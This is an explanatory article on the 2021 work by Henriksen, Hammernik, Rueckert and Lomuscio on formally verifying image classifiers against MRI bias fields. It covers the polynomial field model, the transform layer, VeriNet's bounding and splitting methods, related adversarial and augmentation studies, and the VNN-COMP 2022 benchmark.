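# Verifying image classifiers against MRI bias fields: the 2021 work of Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio

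## What is a bias field, and why try to prove that a classifier withstands it?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of the inside of the body. A bias field is a smooth distortion of brightness that makes the same tissue look lighter in one part of the picture than in another. Engineers also call it intensity inhomogeneity, intensity nonuniformity or the gain field.

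Neural networks that classify scans, for example by type of tumour, take brightness values as input, so a bias field can change the label they return. In *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), Patrick Henriksen, Kerstin Hammernik, Daniel Rueckert and Alessio Lomuscio present a method that can prove that a classifier returns the same label for a given image under every bias field in a defined set.

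### Where the distortion comes from and how large it is

A scanner's transmit coil sends radio pulses that tip the hydrogen nuclei in the body, and a receive coil picks up the signal that follows. Ideally the pulse would be equally strong everywhere. The clinical overview *DSC Perfusion MRI Artefact Reduction Strategies* lists reasons why it often is not, including the coil's design, its position relative to the patient, the patient's tissues and any metal implants. The receive coil adds further unevenness because it does not pick up signal equally well from every point. Hou (2006), in *A Review on MR Image Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction*, calls this unevenness particularly severe with surface coils, which technicians lay directly against the body.

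Stronger magnets produce stronger bias fields. According to Despotović, Goossens and Philips (2015), in *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*, the bias field is almost invisible at 0.5 tesla but strong enough to disturb computer analysis in modern scanners, at 1.5 or 3 tesla. At 7 tesla the radio waves interfere with one another more, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Neuro MRI Acquisition* (2024) describes altered contrast and patches where the signal drops out.

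Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, writes that the effect is commonly 10 to 20% across the image. Despotović and colleagues report that trained experts can still analyse images visually at levels of 10 to 30%, but that the performance of automatic methods "decreases greatly" when a bias field is present. Hoffmann's figure comes from a tutorial on brain imaging, and the effect can be worse in other parts of the body. *Sinusoidal Sensitivity Calculation for Line Segment Geometries* (2022) compares a standard simulated brain scan with a scan of a patient's thorax, where the field is more intense and changes sharply at the edge of the anatomy.

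The usual mathematical description is a multiplication. If tᵢ is the true intensity at pixel i, bᵢ the value of the bias field there and nᵢ some random noise, the scanner records

xᵢ = bᵢ · tᵢ + nᵢ,

where b changes only slowly from one pixel to the next. Some invented numbers show why this troubles a computer. Let one tissue have a true intensity of 100 and its neighbour 115. Where the field is 1.1 the darker tissue appears at 110; where the field is 0.9 the brighter tissue appears at 103.5. The order has flipped, and no single brightness threshold separates the two any more. Hou shows the same thing in real head scans, where the intensity values of different tissues overlap markedly.

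The multiplicative model is a simplification. Despotović and colleagues note that it describes the receive coil's effect well, but that the effect of an uneven transmit pulse is more complicated and depends on the patient's shape and electrical properties and on the pulse sequence. Researchers still use the model because it works well enough for brain scans.

Hospitals and laboratories use correction programs that estimate b and divide it out, and many processing pipelines run one routinely. Good correction can improve images greatly. In experiments with *Angel* (2026), a method for reconstructing fetal scans, switching on the built-in correction improved image fidelity by 9.68 decibels at the strongest of six simulated bias levels. But these programs have to estimate a field that nobody has observed. Zhu, Cetin and colleagues (2025) explain in *VHU-Net* that N4ITK, one of the best-known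 programs, relies on an assumption about uniform tissue intensity that holds for the brain but fails in the abdomen and prostate. They also point out that scans free of any bias field are extremely scarce, so many developers grade new correction methods against N4ITK's output. Even after correction, some unknown remainder of the field will often reach the classifier.

### Evidence that bias fields mislead networks

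Before 2021 there was already a direct demonstration, though on X-rays. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested whether someone could fool a diagnostic network by altering only the bias field. (X-ray images have bias fields too, caused by spatial variation in the radiation.) They described the logarithm of the field by a polynomial in the pixel coordinates, which keeps it smooth, and allowed mild warping of the coordinates so that the field could adapt locally. Then, over ten steps, they adjusted the coefficients of the polynomial and the warping in the direction that raised the network's error, with a penalty for straying too far.

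The team trained three standard image networks, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNet, on 5,863 chest X-rays, each either normal or showing pneumonia. The networks reached accuracies of 88 to 89%. The bias field attack succeeded in 38.7% of cases against ResNet50, 34.5% against DenseNet121 and 33.5% against MobileNet. Established attacks that alter pixels individually succeeded far more often, most of them in 100% of cases, but they left visible speckle that real X-rays rarely contain.

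Tian and colleagues also tested whether a field built against one network would fool others. Fields made for ResNet50 also fooled DenseNet121 in 14.05% of cases and MobileNet in 7.57%, compared with 0.18% and 1.08% for the best pixel-by-pixel attacks. This result is more relevant to a hospital because scanner distortions aren't tailored to a particular network, so a weakness that several networks share is closer to the accidental case than one found by attacking a single model.

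These rates still describe the worst field that a search could find, and don't estimate how often a machine in ordinary use would produce such a field. The attack discouraged large coefficients but set no percentage limit on the change in brightness, so it is hard to compare with Hoffmann's 10 to 20%. It does show that harmful smooth fields exist and that an optimiser can find them quickly.

In the same year, a study from Imperial College London's BioMedIA group used the idea to train a network. In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to outline the heart muscle in MRI scans, and during training they applied bias fields chosen to disturb its output. A four-by-four grid of control points defined each field, and no pixel's factor could differ from 1 by more than 0.3. Chen and colleagues write that the artefact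 can be regarded as a "physical attack". Rueckert is the study's last author, so one of the four people who wrote the 2021 verification paper had already worked on bias fields as a threat to neural networks.

With only one labelled patient to learn from, ordinary random augmentation gave an average Dice score of 0.560 (Dice measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, with 1 for a perfect match). Adding adversarial bias fields raised the score to 0.650, while adding adversarial pixel noise raised it only to 0.570. The gap narrowed with three labelled patients, where bias fields raised the score from 0.796 to 0.826 and noise raised it to 0.811. The team measured accuracy on scans it had first run through a bias correction program. The results therefore show that training on realistic distortions helps more than training on noise when data are scarce, but this test did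 not measure how the trained network would behave under the worst bias field.

### Testing many images and proving something about all of them

A developer can test whether a classifier withstands bias fields by applying random ones to a scan with *RandomBiasField*, a function in the medical imaging library TorchIO, then running the classifier on, say, a thousand such copies and counting the errors. A more thorough test is to search for fields that cause errors, as Tian and colleagues did. With either method, a failure is conclusive because it provides a field that changes the label. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, since the test covers only the fields that were tried.

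A classifier can't be tested on every possible bias field. One common description of a bias field in a two-dimensional image has 16 coefficients (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023, *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*). Trying ten values for each coefficient would produce 10¹⁶ images. A computer processing a million images every second would need more than 300 years to classify them all, and the test would still miss the values in between.

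A proof covers the cases that testing misses because it works on the formula the network computes, instead of on individual images. For example, a toy classifier's score for "tumour" minus its score for "no tumour" might equal 3b − 2, where b is a single brightness factor between 0.9 and 1.1. This difference is at least 0.7 over that range, so the classifier answers "tumour" for all infinitely many values of b. Real networks compute formulas with millions of terms, and it is hard to find a lower limit that is both correct and high enough to be useful.

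A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives that image the same label before and after every perturbation in an allowed set. The property is "local" because it concerns a single image. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats this as a weakness, since developers can check the property only for a finite collection of images, one at a time.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove local robustness or find a counterexample, meaning a perturbation in A that changes the label. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier must be sound for its proofs to be trusted, but an incomplete one can still be very useful. It will sometimes return "unknown" for an image on which the classifier is robust, while a complete verifier may run past any reasonable time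 limit.

### Why the usual perturbation set fits badly

All of this depends on the choice of A. Most verification research has used white-noise perturbations, in which every pixel may change independently by up to a fixed amount. Mathematicians call this set an L-infinity ball, which is a box with one dimension for each pixel. It suits verification algorithms well because each pixel has a lowest and a highest value.

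A box, which lets each pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount, is a poor fit for bias fields. Suppose intensities run from 0 to 1 and the verifier allows each pixel to change by 0.01. A 10% bias field shifts a mid-grey pixel by 0.05, so a proof for that box does not cover it. Widening the box to 0.1 includes every 10% bias field, but also a huge number of speckled images that no scanner would produce. This is because the box lets all 16,384 pixels of a 128 by 128 scan vary independently, while the polynomial description of a bias field has only 16 values that can vary.

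In the X-ray experiment, one of the pixel-by-pixel attacks that Tian and colleagues ran, with changes of at most 0.1, succeeded on 100% of cases for all three networks. A sound verifier therefore could not have proved any of those classifications robust against such changes, even for the roughly three-fifths of images on which the bias field attack had failed. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam complain more generally, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, that perturbations which treat pixels independently have very little direct application in medical imaging.

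Lomuscio had worked on alternatives before. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) defined local robustness to geometric changes, such as rotation, and photometric changes, such as a shift in brightness. They showed that earlier definitions could not express this kind of robustness. Their experiments used a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

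### The 2021 paper

Medical imaging researchers had also seen this need. In *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing*, Rueckert and Schnabel (2019) listed safety among the open challenges of their field. They noted that formal verification was already possible for some traditional models but much harder for neural networks, and that most recent work had studied attacks instead.

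The bias field paper combined Henriksen and Lomuscio's work on verification, including VeriNet, a verifier they had published the year before, with Rueckert and Hammernik's work on medical imaging. It came from Imperial and the Technical University of Munich, which lists it under its Chair of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Medicine. The four presented it at the 32nd British Machine Vision Conference, held online from 22 to 25 November 2021.

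Henriksen and Lomuscio continued this work at Safe Intelligence, which both list as an affiliation in their 2023 paper on training networks to resist bias fields. According to STAI CDT (2023), the doctoral training centre from which Henriksen graduated, the company is an Imperial College London spinout, and Henriksen had joined it full-time to continue researching robustness.

In their 2021 paper, Henriksen and colleagues set out to verify image classifiers against smooth changes of intensity "that frequently occur in computer vision". An MRI bias field is one example and uneven lighting in a photograph is another. Hou had already noted that the two have nearly the same mathematical form. The experiments therefore cover the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as well as NYU's fastMRI scans, with networks of up to 11 million adjustable parameters. To verify these networks, the team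 expressed the bias field as an operation inside a neural network, so that a verifier built for white noise could work on it.

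## How does a bias field become something a verifier can handle?

Verifiers built for white noise take a separate range for each input, but in a bias field a few coefficients change all the pixels together. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* therefore gives the verifier a slightly larger network that takes the coefficients as input and computes the pixels from them.

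### The polynomial model

Henriksen and Lomuscio restated the 2021 definition in their 2023 paper. In the simplest case the image is a single row of n pixels, numbered from 1 to n, and a bias field of order k has the value

B(i) = a₀ + a₁(i/n) + a₂(i/n)² + … + aₖ(i/n)ᵏ

at pixel i. The coefficients are a₀ to aₖ. Each one sets the strength of a fixed pattern along the row: a₀ controls a flat pattern, a₁ a straight ramp, and the later ones ramps that curve. The values of one such pattern at all n pixels form a basis vector. If k is small, no mixture of these patterns can jump from one pixel to the next in a long row, so the field is smooth.

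The perturbed image is

x ⊙ B(aₘ) + B(aₐ),

where x is the original image and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The coefficients aₘ describe a field that multiplies the intensities, as a scanner's does, and aₐ describe a field that adds to them. If the first coefficient in aₘ is 1 and all the others are 0, the image stays as it was. The starting point is the image as recorded, so for a scan that already has a bias field the coefficients describe further distortion on top of it.

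In a two-dimensional image with n rows and m columns, each pattern is a product (i/n)ᵗ(j/m)ᵍ, where t and g each run from 0 to k. A third-order field (k = 3) therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients. The order limits the power of each coordinate separately, so the total degree of a third-order field can reach six. A polynomial with a total degree of at most three would have ten coefficients.

Polynomials are a conventional way to represent MRI bias fields. Henriksen and Lomuscio cite a 1993 study that used them to model unevenness from a scanner's body coil, and TorchIO's bias field function also combines polynomial terms, with a default order of 3.

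Brightness and contrast changes are the zero-order cases, in which only the flat pattern remains. Adding the same number to every pixel changes the brightness. Multiplying every pixel by the same number changes the contrast, because it stretches or shrinks the differences between pixels. Photo editors usually stretch contrast around mid-grey, which takes both operations. For example, doubling the contrast around a mid-grey of 0.5 turns a pixel value x into 2x − 0.5.

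Henriksen and Lomuscio define robustness over a set in which every coefficient can vary independently by up to a fixed amount from a chosen centre. This amount can also differ between coefficients, as it does in the experiments. The set is a box, as it is for white noise, but its dimensions are coefficients instead of pixels.

### The transform layer

For a fixed image and a multiplicative field, the perturbed value of pixel i is

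xᵢ · a₀ + xᵢ(i/n) · a₁ + xᵢ(i/n)² · a₂ + …

The powers in this expression apply to the pixel's position, which never changes. Each coefficient appears once, multiplied by a constant. The perturbed pixels are therefore a linear function of the coefficients, and an ordinary fully connected layer can compute any linear function.

The transform layer computes the biased image from the bias field's coefficients. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per pixel and one column per coefficient. The column for a multiplicative coefficient is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the matching basis vector, and the column for an additive coefficient is the basis vector alone. Placing this layer before a classifier N gives a new network, N(W·a), whose input is the list of coefficients a.

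For any choice of coefficients, the new network returns the same output as N does on the perturbed image, so a proof about the new network is also a proof about N. If the verifier finds coefficients that change the label, multiplying them by W produces the perturbed image, which a person can inspect. Because the added layer introduces no approximation, it preserves any soundness or completeness guarantees the verifier has.

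The drawback is that each image needs its own transform layer, because the layer's weights now include the image. The classifier's weights stay the same.

The idea of encoding perturbations as extra network layers predates the 2021 paper. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced Semantify-NN, a framework that places "semantic perturbation layers" before a classifier so that existing verifiers can handle more than white noise. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) trace the idea to Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2018 work. The 2021 paper's contribution was to apply the idea to smooth fields that vary across the image.

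The method requires the polynomial to represent the field itself. In their attack on X-ray classifiers, Tian and colleagues instead used a polynomial for the logarithm of the field. This guarantees a positive factor at every pixel, but it makes the pixel values exponential in the coefficients, which a single linear layer cannot compute.

The encoding can be used with other verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark that the VeriNet team submitted, with a separate transform network for each CIFAR-10 image. Each network has 45,000 nodes but only 16 inputs, compared with about 3,100 inputs in the competition's white-noise benchmarks on CIFAR-10. Two rival verifiers, α,β-CROWN from a group of American universities and MN-BaB from ETH Zurich, entered every benchmark, including this one.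 Their developers could treat each transform network as an ordinary network with a range for each input.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The benchmark uses only 16 coefficients for all of them, so red, green and blue have to share one field. It therefore covers changes in the brightness of the light across a photograph, but not in its colour.

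### An example with two pixels

Take an image with just two pixels, of intensity 0.4 and 0.8, and a first-order multiplicative field. The basis vectors are (1, 1) for the flat pattern and (0.5, 1) for the ramp, since i/n is 1/2 at the first pixel and 2/2 at the second. Multiplying each basis vector by the image gives the two columns of the transform layer, (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Its rows are then (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), so the perturbed pixels are

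x₁′ = 0.4a₀ + 0.2a₁
x₂′ = 0.8a₀ + 0.8a₁.

With a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0, the two pixels have their original values, 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose a₀ can range over [0.9, 1.1] and a₁ over [−0.1, 0.1]. The first pixel is lowest when both coefficients are lowest, at 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.34, and highest when both are highest, at 0.44 + 0.02 = 0.46. By the same calculation, the second pixel ranges from 0.64 to 0.96.

The two pixels cannot take every pair of values from these ranges. If the first is 0.34, both coefficients must be at their lowest, so the second must be 0.64. The reachable pairs form a thin parallelogram that fills one sixth of the rectangle [0.34, 0.46] × [0.64, 0.96]. A verifier that tracks only the two ranges must cover the whole rectangle, and the size of the field a verifier can handle depends on how much it tracks.

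### The coefficient box used in the experiments

The experiments use a third-order field that is purely multiplicative, so it has 16 coefficients. The constant term lies in [1 − ε, 1 + ε] and each of the other 15 coefficients lies in [−ε/15, ε/15], according to Henriksen and Lomuscio, who reuse these 2021 ranges.

These ranges determine how far the field can change a pixel. The constant term moves the factor away from 1 by at most ε. Each of the other 15 terms is a coefficient of size at most ε/15 multiplied by a pattern. The patterns are products of fractions no greater than 1, so they never exceed 1, and the 15 terms together change the factor by at most ε. The factor therefore stays between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. The competition benchmark used the 2021 paper's value of ε = 0.06, which keeps the factor between 0.88 and 1.12.

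Only the pixel in the last row and last column can reach these extremes, because i/n and j/m both equal 1 there, and so does every pattern. At the opposite corner the fractions are close to 0 and the 15 patterns nearly vanish, leaving only the constant term. In a 128 by 128 image with ε = 0.06, the factor ranges from about 0.94 to 1.06 at that corner and from about 0.93 to 1.07 at the centre. If rows and columns count from the top left, the box allows about twice as much change at the bottom right as at the top left.

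This lopsidedness comes from where the numbering starts, not from scanners or lighting. Because of it, mirroring an image changes what the verifier checks. A classifier that treats left and right identically could be robust on a scan but not on its mirror image, because the strongest distortion would fall on a different part of the anatomy.

The bound of 2ε also overstates how uneven the field can be. Half of the bound comes from the constant term, which brightens or darkens the whole image equally. Only the other 15 terms can make the factor vary between pixels, and the factors at any two pixels in an image always differ by less than ε. At ε = 0.06, the field is therefore milder than the 10 to 20% variation that Hoffmann describes as common in brain scans.

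### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Multiplying by the bias field can push a pixel out of range. If intensities run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 multiplied by 1.12 becomes 1.064. An image format with a fixed maximum would store that pixel as 1, so a proof about the unclipped value would concern an image the classifier never receives.

The software that Henriksen and Lomuscio built in 2023 deals with this by adding a clipping layer after the transform layer. It computes

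−(ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 1) − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The inner ReLU removes negative intensities. The outer one becomes zero as soon as the intensity passes 1, and the remaining arithmetic then returns exactly 1. For x = 1.064, the inner ReLU gives 1.064, adding 1 to its negative gives −0.064, the outer ReLU turns this into 0, and the result is 1. An intensity of 0.3 passes through unchanged.

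Clipping adds two ReLU nodes per pixel, or 32,768 for a 128 by 128 scan, a noticeable addition to the 311,000 in the MRI classifier from the 2023 experiments. Most of the new nodes are easy for a verifier, though, because a ReLU node causes difficulty only when its input could be either positive or negative. With factors between 0.88 and 1.12, no pixel can become negative, so the inner ReLU has no effect. The outer ReLU matters only for pixels that could exceed 1, which are those that start above about 0.89.

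The extra layers are more of a burden in training, where the software computes bounds repeatedly. The bounding method that Henriksen and Lomuscio recommend made each pass through the data 8 to 9 times slower than standard training for a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, and more than 25 times slower for the MRI network. They attribute the difference mainly to the larger transform and clipping layers.

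### Haze, contrast and blur

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) covers three other changes that occur in real photographs, each with a single strength, s, between 0 and 1. Haze mixes each pixel value x with a fixed colour C, giving (1 − s)x + sC. Contrast changes x to (x − 0.5s)/(1 − s), clipped to the range 0 to 1. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and s sets the width of the average.

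Haze is linear in s, and on a grey image it is a zero-order bias field with multiplicative coefficient 1 − s and additive coefficient sC. Paterson and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and gave the haze formula to the verifier Marabou as a list of equations, one for each input value. Adding a transform layer to the network would describe the same problem in a form that any verifier can use, whereas these equations are written specifically for Marabou.

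They ran formal verification only for haze and used testing for contrast and blur. The contrast formula divides by 1 − s, so it isn't linear in s. With c = 1/(1 − s) as the input instead, the formula before clipping becomes cx + (1 − c)/2, which is linear in c. A transform layer followed by a clipping layer could therefore have handled contrast as well.

In the haze results, testing missed a failure that verification found. For 30 traffic signs, the two methods agreed on the haze strength at which the classifier first failed. But for one CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, testing put the first failure at 0.365, while the verifier Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car from 0.0723 to at least 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, and failed again at 0.365. The test searched by repeatedly halving an interval, which works only if the classifier keeps failing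 at every strength above the first failure.

Paterson and colleagues also found that robustness to white noise is a poor predictor of robustness to haze. On one traffic sign, two networks first failed at the same white-noise level, 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a strength of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

A bias field changes each pixel separately, so it cannot represent blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. In 2025, Brückner and Lomuscio encoded blur by fixing its width and using a single input, z, to move the image in a straight line from the original at z = 0 to the fully blurred version at z = 1. Each pixel is then linear in z, so a transform layer with one input is enough. On a CIFAR-10 network with 11.7 million parameters, they proved robustness to mild blur for 46 of 50 images and found counterexamples for the other four.

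For comparison, they tried an older method on the same network. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood, and it could not prove robustness for any of the 50 images. Its guarantee would be much broader, covering every possible way of averaging neighbouring pixels. For most images, the verifier found actual counterexamples in that larger set, so a more powerful verifier would not have helped for those images.

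## How does VeriNetBF reach large networks, and what did it prove?

VeriNetBF extends VeriNet, a general-purpose verifier. VeriNet works with margins, each of which is the correct label's score minus the score of one wrong label, so a network with ten classes has nine. The classifier is locally robust if every margin stays above zero for all allowed inputs.

### Interval bounds and symbolic bounds

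Interval bound propagation is the least computationally demanding way to find a lower limit for a margin. It gives each node a lowest and a highest value, calculating each layer's ranges from those of the previous layer. It ignores dependencies between nodes.

The two-pixel image shows how this can make a proof fail. Its first pixel ranges from 0.34 to 0.46 and its second from 0.64 to 0.96. Suppose the classifier's margin is x₂′ − 1.5x₁′, which is 0.2 for the original image. Interval bounds combine the lowest second pixel with the highest first pixel and give 0.64 − 1.5 × 0.46 = −0.05. Because this lower bound is below zero, it doesn't prove that the classification stays the same. But no bias field in the box produces that pair of pixels, because the second pixel is 0.96 when the first is 0.46.

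Symbolic interval propagation keeps the formulas instead of the ranges. Substituting the expressions for the two pixels gives

(0.8a₀ + 0.8a₁) − 1.5(0.4a₀ + 0.2a₁) = 0.2a₀ + 0.5a₁.

With a₀ at least 0.9 and a₁ at least −0.1, the margin is at least 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. The classifier therefore assigns the same label under every field in the box.

In 2023, Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that interval bounds gain nothing from the transform layer when the perturbation is a change in brightness. Interval bounds on the network's output are the same whether the perturbation adds a single number between −λ and λ to all pixels or adds white noise of up to λ. In both cases, pixel i ranges from xᵢ − λ to xᵢ + λ after the perturbation, and interval bounds pass only this range to the rest of the network. They expect similar looseness for bias fields of higher order.

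### Enclosing a ReLU node between two lines

Symbolic formulas pass through linear layers exactly, but a ReLU node has a bend at zero. If the node's input, z, is always positive or always negative, the node is called stable and the formula remains exact. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier has to approximate.

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), used two parallel lines for this. The upper line is

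u(z − l)/(u − l),

which meets the ReLU function at both ends of the range. The lower line is uz/(u − l), which has the same slope and passes through the origin. The true output always lies between them, and the gap between the lines is −ul/(u − l).

VeriNet carries one formula per node through the network, always using the lower lines, and stores the gap at each unstable node as a separate error. At the output, it subtracts the errors that could reduce the margin. These separate errors also show how much each node contributes to the uncertainty.

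In the two-pixel example, suppose a hidden node has the input z = x₂′ − 2x₁′. Substitution gives z = 0.4a₁, which lies between −0.04 and 0.04, so the gap between the two lines is 0.02. If the verifier used only the pixel ranges, it would bound z between −0.28 and 0.28, and the gap would be 0.14. Loose bounds in one layer lead to looser approximations in the next, and the looseness accumulates in a deep network.

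### Searching for a counterexample

Let h be the output of this ReLU node, and suppose the margin is now h − 0.25z + 0.005. (The term −0.25z can reach the output through other nodes.) Replacing h with its lower line, 0.5z, gives 0.25z + 0.005, which can be as low as −0.005, so the bound does not prove the label.

VeriNet passes the resulting inequalities to a linear programming solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of linear inequalities or shows that none exist. If the solver finds no possible counterexample for any wrong label, the proof is complete. In this example, the solver could return a₁ = −0.1, where the bound is negative. VeriNet then runs the real network on this input and gets z = −0.04, h = 0 and a true margin of 0.015, so the candidate was a false alarm caused by the approximation.

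VeriNet uses the candidate as the starting point for gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that reduce the true margin while keeping the input inside the allowed box. In this example, the search would lower the margin to 0.005 at a₁ = 0, but no lower.

This search made a large difference in the 2020 experiments, which used white noise. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, VeriNet found a counterexample in less than a second in each of the 453 cases where the classifier was not robust. An earlier verifier, Neurify, ran for an hour on several of these cases without reaching an answer.

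### Splitting nodes

If the search fails, VeriNet splits a node into two problems, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. In each, the ReLU function is a straight line. In the example, h = 0 in the first problem and the margin is −0.25z + 0.005. In the second, h = z and the margin is 0.75z + 0.005. The margin is at least 0.005 in both problems, which proves the label.

A network with N ReLU nodes could require 2ᴺ such problems. VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks because that number is finite, but there are too many problems to solve in practice unless a few well-chosen splits are enough. Neurify split nodes layer by layer, starting with the first layer. VeriNet instead picks the node whose stored error has the greatest effect on the output. On the digit networks, VeriNet took about a tenth of Neurify's time for most of the robust images that needed splitting.

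*DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) improved the choice of which node to split. Splitting a node removes its own error, which the paper calls the direct effect. It also narrows the ranges of later nodes, so the lines around those nodes move closer together. VeriNet had ignored this indirect effect. DeepSplit estimates what fraction of each later node's error a split would remove, multiplies it by that node's score, and adds the results to the direct effect. It calculates the scores from the last hidden layer backwards, so each node's score includes effects several layers ahead. DeepSplit was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than other leading verifiers at the time and had 21 to 34% fewer timeouts.

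White noise remained difficult even with good splitting. In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLU nodes, which they believed was the largest any complete method had verified. They allowed an hour per image and measured the noise in brightness levels, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With noise of up to 0.2 levels, VeriNet proved 37 of 50 images robust, found counterexamples for nine and left four undecided. With noise of up to 0.5 levels, it proved none robust, found counterexamples for 13 and left 37 undecided.

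The bias fields allowed at ε = 0.06 can change a mid-grey pixel by about 8 to 15 levels, depending on its position. A verifier that kept only each pixel's range would probably fail to verify an ordinary classifier, because white-noise counterexamples are already common when pixels change by only half a level.

VeriNet's proofs assume exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet is not sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle make it accept a false proof. They knew of no case in robustness verification where this had happened. DeepPoly, one of the methods they compared it with, does account for rounding.

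### The four additions of 2021

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* extends VeriNet with the bias field encoding, support for graphics processors (GPUs), input-domain splitting and a symbolic pre-processing step. The encoding is the transform layer, which reduces the number of inputs to 16 in the experiments. This also makes the other three additions more effective.

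A symbolic formula needs one coefficient per input plus a constant, so 16 inputs require 17 numbers per node. For a network with 6.5 million ReLU nodes, the formulas would occupy about 0.44 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits easily on a GPU. For white noise on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, each formula would need 150,529 numbers, and the same network would need nearly four terabytes. The stored errors take additional memory in both cases.

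The number of calculations grows in the same way. According to the 2023 analysis by Henriksen and Lomuscio, carrying separate lower and upper formulas forward through a network takes about 2(n + 1) times as many calculations as classifying one image, where n is the number of inputs. This is 34 times as many for a bias field with 16 coefficients, compared with 6,146 times for white noise on a CIFAR-10 image and 32,770 times for white noise on a 128 by 128 scan.

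GPUs suit propagating formulas because it mostly means applying the same layer to many columns of numbers at once. The 2020 version of VeriNet computed its bounds on CPUs and used a library that supports GPUs only for the gradient search.

Because forward propagation is fast, it is also useful as a symbolic pre-processing step. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a verifier first runs a fast forward pass to get rough bounds, then applies a slower method to get tighter ones. The slower method can skip any node that the first pass shows to be stable, because that node needs no approximation.

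### Why splitting the inputs works for bias fields

Input-domain splitting cuts the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and proves the property on each one. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges throughout the network, so some unstable nodes become stable and the lines bounding the others move closer together. Each smaller box is also an ordinary verification problem that the verifier can solve independently.

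Halving the range of every coefficient once would produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 boxes. Checking them all is a lot of work but possible, and the verifier can stop splitting a box once it proves the label there. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

A single cut also has a far greater effect with a bias field than with white noise, because the constant coefficient a₀ affects every pixel. In the box used for the experiments, halving the range of a₀ removes a quarter of the possible variation in brightness at the bottom right corner of the image and nearly half at the top left. With white noise, halving the range of one pixel value leaves the ranges of the other 3,071 unchanged.

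The verifier chooses which coefficient to split using a score already developed for DeepSplit. Splitting an input has no direct effect, because an input has no approximation error of its own, but Henriksen and Lomuscio estimate the indirect effect from how much halving the input's range would narrow the range of each later node.

### The size of the networks

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* reports that, with these additions, VeriNetBF can analyse networks with up to 11 million adjustable parameters and 6.5 million ReLU nodes. This is more than 100 times as many ReLU nodes as in the largest network of the 2020 experiments. Much of the increase comes from verifying against a narrower range of image changes, because VeriNetBF had to consider only a few coefficients, while VeriNet in 2020 had to allow for independent changes in 3,072 pixel values.

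These figures also describe the networks' size, not their robustness. A verifier succeeds on an image whether it proves the network robust or finds a counterexample, so VeriNetBF's ability to handle a network with 6.5 million ReLU nodes does not show that the network withstands bias fields.

The 2022 verification competition also combined a large network with few varying inputs in some test cases. Its largest benchmark used VGGNet16, an image classifier with 13.6 million nodes. Müller and colleagues list between 1 and 95,000 varying inputs for that benchmark's test cases.

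### The 2022 competition

The VeriNet team's bias field benchmark for the competition used a much smaller network than the largest ones in the 2021 paper. The network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers and 363,000 parameters, counting those in the transform layer. The time limit was five minutes per image, and the rules capped each benchmark at six hours, so it could contain at most 72 images.

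A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 100 for a wrong answer, with small bonuses for speed. If two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the claim that a network was not robust only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. They scaled the scores so the best tool on each of the 12 benchmarks received 100.

Five of the 11 tools entered the bias field benchmark. CGDTest searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and cannot prove robustness. VeraPak was configured to find counterexamples quickly. The other three, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, finished first, second and third in the competition overall. All three combine linear bounds with splitting and use GPUs. MN-BaB can also split the input domain, an option its developers could switch on for particular benchmarks.

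The overall ranking covers very different tasks, from database indexing to aircraft maintenance, so it is weak evidence about which tool handles bias fields best, but it shows that VeriNet's general approach was competitive. The version that competed is not public, so its results are harder for outsiders to reproduce. α,β-CROWN has since become one of the standard tools for verifying larger networks.

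### Faster bounds since 2021

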